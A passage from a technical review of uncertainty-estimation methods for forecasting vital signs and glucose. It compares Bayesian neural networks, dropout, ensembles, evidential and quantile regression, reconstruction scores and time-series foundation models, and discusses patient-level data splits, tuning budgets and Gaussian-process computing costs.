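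Islam and colleagues forecast blood glucose with mean-field BNNs built from convolutional layers. They trained on three days of records from each of four people with type 1 diabetes, adapted the networks to a fifth person over six days, and tested them on one later day. They tried progressively larger networks until one met their criterion, at 26,729 weights. Its intervals came close to their stated coverage, while those of the three smaller networks were much too narrow. This is the evidence closest to vital-sign forecasting, but the test covers one day for one person, and they also used that day to choose the network.

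The criterion was also lenient, requiring only that the average negative log predictive density be 15 or less in every forecast window. A forecast with a standard deviation of 12 mg/dL meets that limit even when the actual value is 60 mg/dL (five standard deviations) away. With a limit of 8, the chosen network would have failed in 17 of 24 windows.

Islam and colleagues also make the noise term too narrow. They fix its standard deviation at 6 mg/dL to represent sensor error, so the spread of the weights has to account for unrecorded snacks, exercise and everything else missing from the input. An analyst who read that spread as model uncertainty would wrongly expect more data to remove it. In a companion test on simulated heart-rhythm signals, removing the model variance from the score did not change which networks passed.

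### Whether a BNN forecasts more accurately

Averaging over many sets of weights can improve the forecast as well as its interval. Kim tested this with Koopa, a neural network designed for time series, on six standard datasets, none of which contains patient-monitoring data. For five datasets, the networks forecast 48 steps from the previous 96. For the sixth, which tracks influenza-like illness in the US population, they forecast 24 steps from the previous 48. The table gives squared errors on standardised data, with the spread over ten runs. The last column shows Kim's own method, which fits the same kind of Gaussian by matching the slope of its log density to that of the posterior instead of maximising the ELBO.

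| Dataset | Ordinary Koopa | Mean-field BNN, ELBO | Mean-field BNN, Kim's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.1281 ± 0.0002 | 0.1231 ± 0.0182 | 0.1228 ± 0.0181 |
| Transformer temperature | 0.2413 ± 0.0043 | 0.2415 ± 0.0048 | 0.2375 ± 0.0028 |
| Exchange rates | 0.0475 ± 0.0025 | 0.0469 ± 0.0014 | 0.0455 ± 0.0014 |
| Influenza-like illness | 2.2084 ± 0.1340 | 2.2233 ± 0.0648 | 2.0764 ± 0.0250 |
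| Road traffic | 0.4359 ± 0.0002 | 0.4302 ± 0.0003 | 0.4290 ± 0.0003 |
| Weather | 0.1255 ± 0.0006 | 0.1273 ± 0.0006 | 0.1265 ± 0.0003 |

Kim's method beat the ordinary network on five of the six datasets, by 1.6 to 6%, but only the 1.6% gain on road traffic was larger than the spread between runs. On the sixth dataset, weather, both BNNs did worse than the ordinary network. The standard ELBO version performed about the same as the ordinary network overall, ahead on three datasets and behind on three.

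The study doesn't show whether the BNN's uncertainty estimates were useful, because the ordinary Koopa had no noise output and so no probability score to compare. Toure and colleagues gave their ordinary network a noise output, and its squared error was 8% lower than the mean-field BNN's. But the BNN gave the observed values higher probability on average, and its 90% intervals covered 92% of them, compared with 83% for the ordinary network. Any BNN baseline should therefore be accompanied by an ordinary network with a noise output, since the difference between them measures what the distribution over weights adds.

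## Choosing the newer uncertainty methods to compare with

Most newer uncertainty methods start from an ordinary forecasting network and avoid the computation needed for a full distribution over its weights. They capture different kinds of uncertainty and return different types of output, so differences in their scores can come from a noise term that one method leaves out rather than from the methods themselves.

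| Method | What it computes | Uncertainty captured | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Spread of forecasts when random units are switched off | Model, plus noise if the network has a noise output | Score, or full distribution with a noise output |
| Deep ensemble | Means and noise levels from several separately trained networks | Both | Full distribution |
| Deep evidential regression | Four numbers that define a distribution over the mean and variance | Both in total, but with an unreliable split | Full distribution |
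| Quantile regression | Chosen percentiles of the outcome | Noise | Interval |
| Reconstruction Uncertainty Estimate (RUE) | Error in rebuilding the input from the network's features | Unfamiliarity of the input | Score |
| Time-series foundation model | Forecast distribution from a pretrained network | Mostly noise, with no split | Quantiles, full distribution or sampled paths |

### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

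Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this when the network forecasts. Each run gives a slightly different value, and the spread of these values over ten or more runs is the uncertainty score.

Wang and colleagues used a dropout rate of 20% on the network's second-to-last layer. If the final layer is linear and nothing else is random, the variance of the forecast has a formula:

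$$\text{variance}=\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i c_i^2$$

Here $p$ is the dropout rate and $c_i$ is unit $i$'s contribution to the forecast. If 64 units each move a heart rate forecast up or down by 0.5 beats per minute, the standard deviation is 1.3 beats at a dropout rate of 10%, 2.0 at 20% and 4.0 at 50%. The formula does not include the number of training cases or the size of past errors, so the scale of the score depends heavily on the dropout rate, which the researcher chooses. The score may still rank patients usefully. Infer-Noise, which Wang and colleagues also tested, is similar but adds random noise to the network's intermediate layers instead of switching units off.

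A deep ensemble is the same network trained several times, often five, from different random starting weights. Each member returns a mean and a noise variance. These combine into noise uncertainty and model uncertainty in the same way as draws from a BNN. Wang and colleagues note that ensembles usually give more reliable uncertainty estimates than dropout because their members' forecasts are less correlated, but take longer to train.

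The noise output is essential because without it an ensemble's intervals can be far too narrow, as Toure and colleagues found. Training one shared network with several output heads takes less compute than an ensemble. One of the models in *REV-INR* (2026), a paper on visualising three-dimensional data, has five heads and combines their outputs in the same way. Differences between the heads can't reflect uncertainty about the features they share, so this design probably understates model uncertainty compared with a full ensemble.

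### Deep evidential regression

An evidential network makes one forecast per patient without sampling. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, train it to output four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which define a distribution over the unknown mean and variance of the outcome. The forecast is $\gamma$, and the two kinds of uncertainty are

$$\text{noise variance}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad \text{model variance}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

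The parameter $\nu$ acts like a count of earlier observations that support the mean. If a network forecasts a heart rate of 83 with $\nu=7$, $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=44$, the noise variance is 22 and the model variance is 3.1. The predictive distribution is a Student-t, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution, and its 95% interval runs from 73 to 93.

The weakness is that training compares only the Student-t distribution with the recorded values, and many combinations of the four numbers give the same Student-t. With $\gamma=83$ and $\alpha=3$, these three are identical as forecasts:

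| $\nu$ | $\beta$ | Noise variance | Model variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 44 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 73–93 |
| 1 | 25.1 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 73–93 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 22.9 | 73–93 |

Amini and colleagues add a penalty to the loss that grows with the forecast error and with $\nu$, so $\nu$ falls where errors are large. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) shows that this does not fix the split between noise and model uncertainty. The errors in the first few passes through the training data largely determine $\nu$, so the model variance mostly reflects how quickly the network learned each kind of input. In a test with a constant noise standard deviation of 3, the formula's noise estimate peaked at about 0.7, while the width of the Student-t was close to 3. The paper concludes that only relative values of the model uncertainty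 are meaningful. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion for a wider range of evidential methods.

An evidential network's total uncertainty can still be good. On nine small regression datasets, Amini and colleagues found that the evidential network gave test outcomes the highest probability, or tied for it within the margin of error. It was also three to four times faster than five dropout runs or a five-member ensemble run in parallel, though dropout had a lower average error on six of the nine datasets. An evidential network is therefore a reasonable source of intervals, but a researcher should not use it to tell noise from model uncertainty.

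### Quantile regression

Quantile regression trains a network to output percentiles directly. For the quantile at level $\tau$, the loss for a forecast $q$ and a recorded value $y$ is

$$\tau\,(y-q)\ \text{ if } y\ge q,\qquad (1-\tau)\,(q-y)\ \text{ if } y<q$$

At the 97.5% level, a reading one beat per minute above the forecast adds 0.975 to the loss, while one beat below adds 0.025. The loss is therefore lowest on average when one reading in 40 exceeds the forecast. A second output at the 2.5% level gives the lower end of a 95% interval. The interval can be lopsided, which suits blood pressure if sudden falls are larger than sudden rises.

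The width of a quantile regression interval reflects noise uncertainty, the scatter in the training outcomes. If only two training patients had a heart pump, the network fits those two and cannot widen the interval for a third. Wang and colleagues also point out that quantile regression has no formal coverage guarantee and tends to do badly on data unlike its training set. They cite two earlier intensive-care forecasting models that use it, including He and Chiang's, so a new vital-sign method should be compared with it.

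### Reconstruction Uncertainty Estimate

RUE measures how unfamiliar an input is to a forecaster that has already finished training. It takes four steps:

1. Train the forecaster as usual on squared error. Its early layers, the feature extractor, turn the input window into a list of features, and its last part, the prediction head, turns the features into a forecast.
2. Freeze the feature extractor.
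3. Train a second network, the decoder, to rebuild the original window from the frozen features, using the same training cases.
4. For a new patient, rebuild the window and add up the absolute differences between the real readings and the rebuilt ones. The total is the score.

The decoder is trained second because training both networks together would push the features towards rebuilding the input and might make the forecast worse. Computing the score takes only one pass through each network.

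Suppose a patient's last five heart rates, in standard deviations from the average, are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, and the decoder returns 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, for a score of 0.3. Another patient has 0.2, 2.9, −1.8, 3.1 and 0.3, which the decoder rebuilds as 0.4, 1.6, −0.5, 1.9 and 0.6, for a score of 4.3. The second window is less familiar, but its score measures the error in rebuilding the input, not how many beats the forecast may be off by. Wang and colleagues also keep the errors for each input separate, so that the total does not hide a large error in one signal. Because the score can be computed without recorded outcomes, a hospital could also track it on live data to notice when its patients or sensors have changed.

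The link between this score and forecast error depends on two assumptions. One is that the forecaster does well on inputs similar to its training data and badly on unfamiliar ones. This fails when a familiar input has an unpredictable outcome. A steady heart rate of 80 over five hours is probably among the most common windows in the data, so its score is low, but if the patient then gets a new drug or starts to bleed, the forecast can be wrong by 30 beats per minute. The decoder learns only from inputs, so it cannot learn that some common windows have widely scattered outcomes. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the best possible score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is unrelated to the size of the prediction error.

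The other assumption is that the decoder rebuilds familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. This fails when the forecaster discards details that do not help its forecast. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation under Distribution Shift via Difference Reconstruction* (Xu, Wang and Fan, 2026) shows this with a network that detects glaucoma in photographs of the retina. The rebuilding error was often largest around the blood vessels, which are hard to rebuild, even though the diagnosis depends on the optic disc. Small minute-to-minute jitter in heart rate could have the same effect. If the forecaster averages the jitter away, the decoder cannot restore it, so ordinary jittery windows would get high scores.

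Xu and colleagues attach decoders to two different layers and use the difference between the two reconstructed images as the score. The evidence that this helps is thin. The method separated their training images from a similar set taken elsewhere with an area under the ROC curve of 0.87, against 0.86 for a single decoder on the final features, and each figure varied by 0.03 to 0.04 between runs. They tested only image classification.

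Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, change the score differently, weighting each input's rebuilding error by that input's importance to the prediction. On two cancer datasets, they report much higher correlations with prediction loss than for deep ensembles. However, the ensembles' correlations were so unstable (0.18 ± 0.67 and −0.26 ± 0.31) that the ensembles may have been poorly built. The entropy of a network's predicted probabilities, a standard uncertainty measure, did about as well as the new score on lung cancer (0.68 against 0.69) and better on colorectal cancer (0.70 against 0.60).

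### Time-series foundation models

A time-series foundation model is a forecaster that its developers have pretrained on many series from different fields. A researcher gives it a patient's past readings and gets a forecast, often without any further training. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) groups these models by how they express uncertainty:

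- **Density parameters.** The model outputs the parameters of a formula, such as the centre, width and tail weight of a Student-t distribution. Lag-Llama and the first versions of Moirai do this.
- **Bins.** The model divides the range of values into intervals and gives each one a probability, for example 6% for a systolic pressure between 88 and 90 mmHg. Chronos-T5 and TabPFN-TS work this way.
- **Quantiles.** The model outputs a fixed set of percentiles, trained with the loss from quantile regression. Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 are examples.
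- **Sampled paths.** The model generates many possible futures, and the user counts how many fall below a value. Sundial and TimeDiT are examples.

The format of a model's forecasts limits which clinical questions they can be used to answer. If a model outputs only the 10th to 90th percentiles, these give an 80% interval, but a 95% interval requires guessing the shape of the tails. Sampled paths can be used to estimate the probability that a patient's pressure will fall to 90 mmHg at any point in the next three hours. Separate distributions for each hour are not enough for this, because they do not show whether low values at hours 1, 2 and 3 occur in the same possible future.

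Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared five quantile-based foundation models with ARIMA and N-BEATS, a neural network trained separately on each dataset. Their six datasets included 16 glucose series and six heart rate series. At nine levels from 10% to 90%, they measured the gap between the stated level and the share of readings below the forecast quantile, then averaged the gaps. The foundation models' average was close to or below 0.05 on every dataset except patent counts. ARIMA and N-BEATS had larger gaps, usually because their intervals were too wide. An average of 0.05 still matters, since an 80% interval that misses an extra five percentage points at each end covers only 70%.

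The 2026 calibration study tested 14 models on 55 dataset configurations from GIFT-Eval, the benchmark on which Lin and colleagues tested their Gaussian processes. The average gap was 0.048 to 0.054 for models that output density parameters, 0.050 to 0.074 for quantiles and 0.063 to 0.104 for bins. Sundial, the only model that output sampled paths, had a gap of 0.147, and its 80% intervals covered 40% of outcomes. Output format may not be the cause of these differences, because all five density models belong to the Moirai family and Sundial is a single model. The main comparison also has no classical baseline, so it ranks foundation models only against one another.

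These averages pool all forecasts, and the gaps were about 40% larger when the study measured each horizon separately. Pooling can also hide errors that cancel between high and low forecasts. When one Moirai model forecast pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10th percentile. Adjusting the stated levels with the earliest fifth of the forecast windows cut the pooled gap by 37% on average, but it left errors like this one almost unchanged.

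Some forecasting models become much less well calibrated at longer horizons. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) tested six models on traffic, electricity and share-price data. The baselines were ARIMA, a running average, a random walk with drift and PatchTST, a neural network trained on the target data. On traffic counts, TimesFM's 80% intervals were almost perfectly calibrated 10 seconds ahead but covered only about 7% of outcomes 1,800 seconds ahead. Coverage for Chronos-2 and TiRex stayed within six percentage points of 80% at every horizon. PatchTST covered about 10% at the longest horizon, but the version tested was very small, with one layer, so beating it is little evidence of how the models would compare with well-tuned supervised networks.

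Adler and colleagues found the same overconfidence when a model reaches a long horizon by feeding its own forecasts back in as data. Forecasts three steps ahead should avoid this problem, but minute-by-minute forecasts several hours ahead may not. None of the three studies compares foundation models with a sparse GP, a BNN or a deep ensemble, and only Adler and colleagues name physiological series among their datasets.

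### Dropout against evidential outputs for glucose

*Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* (Tan and McBeth, 2026) compares two of these methods on clinical data from 25 people with type 1 diabetes, whose sensors recorded glucose every five minutes for at least two weeks. The models forecast glucose 30 and 60 minutes ahead from past glucose, insulin doses, carbohydrate intake and one other signal, such as heart rate. Tan and McBeth built ordinary, dropout and evidential versions of a Transformer and of two networks that read the sequence one step at a time, an LSTM and a GRU. The classical baseline was Bayesian ridge regression, a linear model with a Gaussian distribution over its weights.

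These are the results for forecasts 30 minutes ahead, with heart rate as the extra input. The calibration gap is the average difference between the intervals' stated and actual coverage.

| Model | Average relative error | Calibration gap | Rank correlation between uncertainty and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, dropout | 4.66% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| LSTM, evidential | 4.24% | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| GRU, dropout | 4.80% | 0.07 | 0.19 |
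| GRU, evidential | 4.33% | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Transformer, dropout | 4.50% | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Transformer, evidential | 4.14% | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Bayesian ridge regression | 5.69% | 0.12 | 0.48 |

The evidential versions did better on all three measures, and this held for the other inputs and the longer horizon. But Tan and McBeth trained the dropout networks on squared error, without a noise output, so the networks' intervals contain only model uncertainty and were bound to be too narrow. The comparison therefore shows that a network with a noise term beats one without, but not how much the evidential method itself adds. Even the linear model's uncertainty tracked its errors better than any dropout network's did.

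The study does not include a network with an ordinary Gaussian noise output, which would have settled this question. It also lacks a deep ensemble, quantile regression, a GP, a BNN and a naive forecast that repeats the last glucose reading. The missing naive forecast matters most for accuracy, because glucose often changes little in 30 minutes. The test data were later readings from the same 25 people, so the results do not show how any of the models would do on a new patient.

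Tan and McBeth report a related mistake in an earlier evidential glucose forecaster, whose confidence bands included only the model variance. Anyone who reuses published code for an evidential baseline should check that its intervals include both the model variance and the data noise.

### A rule for choosing the set

A comparison should include at least one method of each output type, and always a naive forecast and a deep ensemble. For vital signs, a set that meets the rule is:

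- **Naive forecast:** the last observed value, with an interval based on its past errors.
- **Full distribution:** a deep ensemble of about five networks with noise outputs. Its first member also serves as the ordinary network that should accompany a BNN.
- **Interval:** quantile regression with the same network.
- **Score:** RUE or Monte Carlo dropout.

The sparse GP and the BNN join this set as the established baselines. A foundation model is worth adding because it can run without training, but its percentiles should extend far enough into the tails to answer the clinical question.

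Mixing output types prevents a new method from winning only because the other methods share a weakness, such as the missing noise term in the glucose study. The naive forecast is included because a model can be calibrated while ignoring the recent readings and always returning the series' overall distribution, as *t_0* (2026), which introduces a foundation model, notes. A forecast should therefore have good coverage and also be sharper or more accurate than a simple rule. The ensemble shows whether a new idea adds anything beyond training the same network several times. Wang and colleagues left ensembles out of their vital-sign comparison and tested only single-model methods, which is reasonable when computing time is scarce but doesn't show whether those methods improve on an ensemble.

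The choice within each type depends on what the uncertainty is for. Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 methods on images that several people had labelled. Some of the best at one task, such as spotting unfamiliar inputs, were among the worst at another, such as finding the errors that a better model would avoid. They advise researchers to name the decision that an uncertainty estimate should support. If the aim is to warn staff that a patient is unlike anyone in the training data, RUE is a natural candidate and quantile regression is a weak one. For estimating the chance that systolic pressure will fall to 90 mmHg, the noise term matters more, and the deep ensemble is the strongest competitor.

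## Giving every method the same data, tuning and computing budget

A method can score best in a comparison because its training data overlap with the test data, or because fewer settings were tried for the other methods. Both problems are common in forecasting papers, and researchers can avoid them by fixing the data split, inputs and budget before running any experiments.

### Splitting by patient

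Consecutive windows of length $L$ that start $s$ readings apart share a fraction $(L-s)/L$ of their readings (*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, 2026). A MIMIC case has five input readings and three outcomes, so with one case per minute, neighbouring cases share 7/8 of their readings. If a random 70% of the cases are in the training set, 91% of the test cases have an immediate neighbour there, and that neighbour contains at least two of the three values the model must forecast.

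Removing the overlap is not enough. In *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation*, Subramanian (2026) forecast the force under the feet of 165 walkers from the previous 1.28 seconds of readings and split the data three different ways. The table gives squared errors divided by the variance of the training data. Persistence, which repeats the last value, does badly because the force rises and falls with each step.

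| Model | Random windows | Same recordings, no overlap | New patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 2.92 | 2.92 | 2.93 |
| Ridge regression | 0.217 | 0.225 | 0.246 |
| Simple feed-forward network | 0.146 | 0.157 | 0.176 |
| GRU | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.196 |
| Transformer | 0.144 | 0.160 | 0.176 |

For the GRU, overlap accounts for less than a quarter of the gap between random windows and new patients, and the rest comes from having the same patients on both sides of the split. The GRU is the best model on random windows but the worst of these three networks on new patients, so a researcher using a leaky split would have chosen the wrong one. Persistence involves no training, and its error barely changes across the three test sets, so they are about equally hard.

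Splitting by recording also leaks information from the training data into the test data. Among the 54 walkers with more than one recording, the GRU's error fell from 0.218 to 0.156 when the training data included a different recording of the same person. Some people in the MIMIC Database also have more than one recording, so splitting by recording could lower the error there too, though the size of the effect may differ because gait is far more regular than blood pressure.

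A model does better on people it was trained on because it can recognise them. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* gives the example of four imaginary people, two healthy and two with Parkinson's disease, who each walk at their own constant speed. With ten records per person and a random split, a model matches each test record to the same person's other records and diagnoses everyone correctly. On people it has no records of, it does no better than chance. A forecasting model can recognise a patient in the same way from their usual blood pressure. *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram* reports that splitting by record significantly inflated performance. Its researchers split by person and capped the number of records from each one, so that a few heavily recorded people could not dominate.

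*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) lists two warning signs that a published split leaks: scores are much better when the data are split by row than by person, or a model can predict a person's identity from the input features. The second sign is easy to check for in vital signs data by training a classifier to guess which patient a window came from.

When a study aims to forecast later readings for patients already in the training data, the researcher should split each record into training and test segments before building the windows. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, compared both orders on four years of daily temperatures. Building the windows first lowered the measured error by up to 20.5% in ten-fold cross-validation, and typically by less than 5% with a single split. Only about a sixth of the test windows in each fold are close enough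 to a split to overlap with training data, so another difference between the two set-ups probably explains part of the 20.5%.

### Keeping calibration patients apart from tuning patients

A comparison with calibrated intervals needs separate groups of patients for training, choosing settings, setting interval widths and testing. Researchers often use the same patients to choose settings and set interval widths, which makes the intervals too narrow. Suppose a BNN has 20 equally good settings, and the squared error of each on the tuning patients varies by 5% by chance. The lowest error will on average appear about 9% lower than it really is. Widths based on those same errors will be about 5% too small, and a nominal 95% interval will cover about 94% of new readings. The bias is small but grows with the amount of tuning, and with 200 settings coverage falls to about 93%. It is nearly absent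 for a GP fitted by marginal likelihood, because the fit does not use the tuning patients.

Wang and colleagues ran their grid searches on the validation patients and seem to have taken the errors that set the interval widths from the same group. On MIMIC, that group has only about six recordings, so splitting it would leave three for tuning and three for calibration. Tuning by five-fold cross-validation on the 40 or so training recordings, with 32 for training and eight for testing in each fold, is a better option. This keeps all six validation recordings for calibration, but trying each setting takes five times as much computing.

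### Inputs, scaling and missing values

The choice of scaling favours some methods over others. Suppose a researcher rescales hourly urine output from 0–1,000 mL to 0–1, and heart rate from 40–180 beats per minute to 0–1. A difference of 50 mL becomes 0.05, and a difference of 15 beats per minute becomes 0.11. A GP with one length-scale for all inputs then gives the urine difference less than half the weight of the heart rate difference, for no clinical reason. A decision tree is unaffected because it only compares each input with a cut-off. It is safer to standardise every input by the mean and standard deviation of the training patients, use the same standardised inputs for every method, and convert forecasts back to their original units before scoring. Including test patients in the mean and standard deviation would be another small leak of test data.

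Filling in missing values can distort uncertainty as well as accuracy. Subramanian hid half of each test window and filled the gap with training averages. The Transformer's error rate rose from 0.179 to 0.608, but its Monte Carlo dropout variance fell from 0.030 to 0.014, so it became more confident as it became less accurate. One likely reason is that average inputs produce small activations, and dropout variance depends on activation size. The test was harsh because the networks had trained only on complete windows. Researchers who expect missing values in practice should train every method on windows with the same kinds of gaps.

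Every method should have the same readings up to the same moment, along with the time since each signal was last measured, and should forecast the same future readings. The input format can differ. Forcing a time-based GP to use a filled-in hourly grid, for example, would put it at a disadvantage. If one method cannot make a forecast for some cases, the researcher should either give it a fallback, such as the last observed value, or drop those cases for every method.

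### A tuning budget fixed in advance

The budget can be set in trials or in hours. Counting trials favours methods that need more computation per trial, because one trial of a five-member ensemble means five trainings. A limit on hours, with every method on the same hardware, is usually fairer. The hours should include every failed run, every repeat in cross-validation and the final trainings. For example, trying 40 settings with five-fold cross-validation takes 200 trainings before the final model is trained.

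Some methods need far more tuning than others. Ober and colleagues searched a grid of up to 96 combinations of settings for SVGP, the minibatch version of a sparse GP, whereas their training recipe for SGPR requires no search.

GPs need less tuning because the marginal likelihood is differentiable in every hyperparameter and can be computed from the training data alone. A GP on the PhysioNet 2012 windows has 27 hyperparameters (25 length-scales, a signal variance and a noise variance), and one optimiser run adjusts them all together. A grid search over three values of each, scored on validation patients, would take $3^{27}$, or 7.6 trillion, training runs.

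A BNN also maximises a bound on the marginal likelihood, but the gap between the bound and the true value is unknown and changes with the prior width and network size, so a higher bound may only mean a tighter approximation. The researcher therefore has to choose the prior width, the weight on the KL term, the initial weight standard deviation, the network size and the learning rate on validation patients. Trying every combination of three values for each takes 243 training runs, so a BNN trained once with a library's default settings is not a tuned baseline. If the budget is set in hours, the researcher can use the GP's remaining time to try other kernels and more inducing points. The GP still needs one check on validation patients, because overlapping windows can make its predictions too confident.

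Every method's settings should also be chosen by the same rule. Wang and colleagues chose the size of RUE's forecaster by its validation loss, and the size of its decoder by how strongly the uncertainty score correlated with the forecast error. They also used this correlation, measured on test patients, as one of their tests of uncertainty quality. They tuned the other methods on "validation performance". If that meant forecast error alone, RUE was the only method tuned to produce a good uncertainty score, which could explain part of its lead in correlation. To remove this doubt, a shared calibration step could turn scores such as RUE's into distributions, and every method's settings could then be chosen by one score of the whole forecast distribution.

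A paper should list the range searched for each setting, the chosen value and the number of trials. If the chosen value lies at the edge of its range, the range was probably too narrow. Wang and colleagues give the range for Infer-Noise, 0.00001 to 0.5, but only single values for the dropout rate and the BNN's prior. They refer readers to their code for the rest.

### What each method costs

In the table, $N$ is the number of training cases, $M$ the number of inducing points, $W$ the number of weights in an ordinary network, $S$ the number of random draws and $K$ the number of networks in an ensemble.

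| Method | Training | Memory | One forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact GP | $N^3$ per optimiser step | $N^2$ | $N$ for the mean, $N^2$ for the variance |
| SGPR | $NM^2+M^3$ per step | $NM+M^2$ | $M$ for the mean, $M^2$ for the variance |
| BNN | One network with twice the parameters | $2W$ | $S$ passes |
| Deep ensemble | $K$ networks | $KW$ | $K$ passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network | $W$ | $S$ passes |
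| Evidential or quantile regression | One network | $W$ | One pass |
| RUE | One network, then one decoder | $W$ plus the decoder | One pass through each |

The GP formulas give the following figures for the two intensive-care datasets. Memory figures assume double precision (eight bytes per number). The last row uses the numbers of inducing points that Wang and colleagues chose.

| | MIMIC, $N$ = 38,769 | PhysioNet 2012, $N$ = 11,608 |
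|---|---|---|
| Exact GP, kernel matrix | 12 GB | 1.1 GB |
| Exact GP, one factorisation ($N^3/3$) | 2 × 10¹³ operations | 5 × 10¹¹ operations |
| SGPR, $M$ = 1,000 | 4 × 10¹⁰ operations | 1 × 10¹⁰ operations |
| SGPR, $M$ = 39 and 103 | 6 × 10⁷ operations | 1 × 10⁸ operations |

A GPU that sustains 10¹² double-precision operations per second would factorise the PhysioNet 2012 matrix in half a second and the MIMIC matrix in 19 seconds. Computing the gradients for the optimiser roughly triples the work, so a fit of 200 steps would take about five minutes on PhysioNet 2012 and a little over three hours on MIMIC. If each signal and horizon has its own hyperparameters, the totals rise to about 80 minutes for the 15 PhysioNet outputs and more than two days for the 18 MIMIC outputs.

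An exact GP is practical on PhysioNet 2012, so anyone who uses a sparse one there should explain why. On MIMIC, the kernel matrix fits on a large GPU, but training an exact GP takes hours or days, so using a sparse GP needs no justification, though the number of inducing points does. At $M$ = 1,000, a step on MIMIC would take about a tenth of a second, and at 5,000 only a few seconds, so computing time does not justify using only 39.

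Training a BNN once takes much less computation than fitting an exact GP. The small network from the BNN section takes about 15,000 operations to process one window, so training it on PhysioNet 2012 for 100 passes takes about 5 × 10¹⁰ operations, a tenth of one exact GP factorisation. Training takes longer than this count suggests because such small calculations leave most of a GPU idle. Most of a BNN's computation comes from repeated training. The 243 trainings of a full grid take about 10¹³ operations in total, roughly as many as 25 factorisations of the PhysioNet matrix.

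### Timed comparisons of exact and sparse GPs

Formulas for computing time leave out the number of optimiser steps, so measured times are a useful check. Ober and colleagues compared SGPR with a conjugate-gradient GP, which approximates the solution to the exact equations by repeated refinement instead of factorising the matrix. Each run had one GPU and an eight-hour limit. The table gives the average negative log probability of the test data (lower is better) at the times when SGPR finished with each number of inducing points.

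| Dataset | Time | Inducing points | SGPR | Conjugate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keggundirected, 54,066 cases | 21 seconds | 200 | −0.681 | −0.302 |
| | 8 minutes | 1,000 | −0.711 | −0.712 |
| | 25 minutes | 2,000 | −0.716 | 826 |
| | 2.3 hours | 5,000 | −0.717 | −0.705 |
| Kin40k, 34,000 cases | 18 seconds | 500 | 0.226 | −0.427 |
| | 45 seconds | 1,000 | −0.079 | −0.580 |
| | 2.5 minutes | 2,000 | −0.400 | −1.123 |
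| | 11 minutes | 5,000 | −0.818 | −1.166 |

On Keggundirected, SGPR was close to its final score within half a minute, while conjugate gradients was unstable, with an average of 826 at one checkpoint. On Kin40k, conjugate gradients led throughout. A table with one row per method and a single time limit would have hidden these differences. The times also favour conjugate gradients because they exclude the tuning of its settings, which other researchers had done on datasets from the same collection.

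Ober and colleagues generally prefer an exact GP where it is feasible, and their results on Pol illustrate why. Pol is also their most useful dataset for judging PhysioNet 2012, because its 12,750 cases with 26 inputs are close to PhysioNet's 11,608 cases with 25. After five minutes on Pol, the exact GP scored −1.120 and SGPR scored −0.457. SGPR needed more than two hours to reach −1.100. On Elevators, with 14,109 cases, SGPR was near its final score within a minute. The exact GP took more than three minutes to match it, so even there a researcher would have waited only a few minutes longer.

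Wenger and colleagues timed an exact GP against SGPR with 1,024 inducing points. With 5,288 cases, the exact GP predicted better and was faster, taking 1 minute 3 seconds while SGPR took 2 minutes 14 seconds. With 15,642 cases, the exact GP was slower (7 minutes 15 seconds, compared with 4 minutes 10 seconds for SGPR), but its average negative log probability was lower (better), at −3.47 compared with −3.02. These times cover only the run with each method's best learning rate, up to the epoch with the best test score. They therefore leave out the search over learning rates and depend on test scores that a researcher would not have in practice.

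### When time is the only input

Fitting a GP to one patient's readings usually takes much less computation than fitting a window-based GP, because each patient has a separate, small matrix. Lerner and colleagues fitted StructGP this way, so the computation grows with the cube of the number of readings per patient, not the cube of the total. Their PhysioNet 2012 data have 5.26 million observations from 12,000 patients, an average of about 440 each. If every patient had 440 readings, factorising all 12,000 matrices would take about 3 × 10¹¹ operations, fewer than factorising the single matrix for the 11,608 windows. The fit took about 45 minutes on one GPU, including 100 rounds of search over settings. They consider the approach efficient up to about 1,000 readings per patient, which a patient with minute-by-minute readings exceeds within a day.

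For longer records, a GP with a Matérn kernel has an equivalent *state-space form*, whose cost grows only linearly with the number of readings. It depends on the fact that, for these kernels, a few numbers describing the curve now contain everything the past can reveal about the future. For the Matérn 3/2 kernel, the numbers are the curve's current value and slope. Over a gap of $\Delta$ hours they change as

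$$\begin{pmatrix} f(t+\Delta)\\ f'(t+\Delta)\end{pmatrix}=e^{-\lambda\Delta}\begin{pmatrix}1+\lambda\Delta & \Delta\\ -\lambda^2\Delta & 1-\lambda\Delta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} f(t)\\ f'(t)\end{pmatrix}+\text{Gaussian noise},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sqrt3}{\ell}$$

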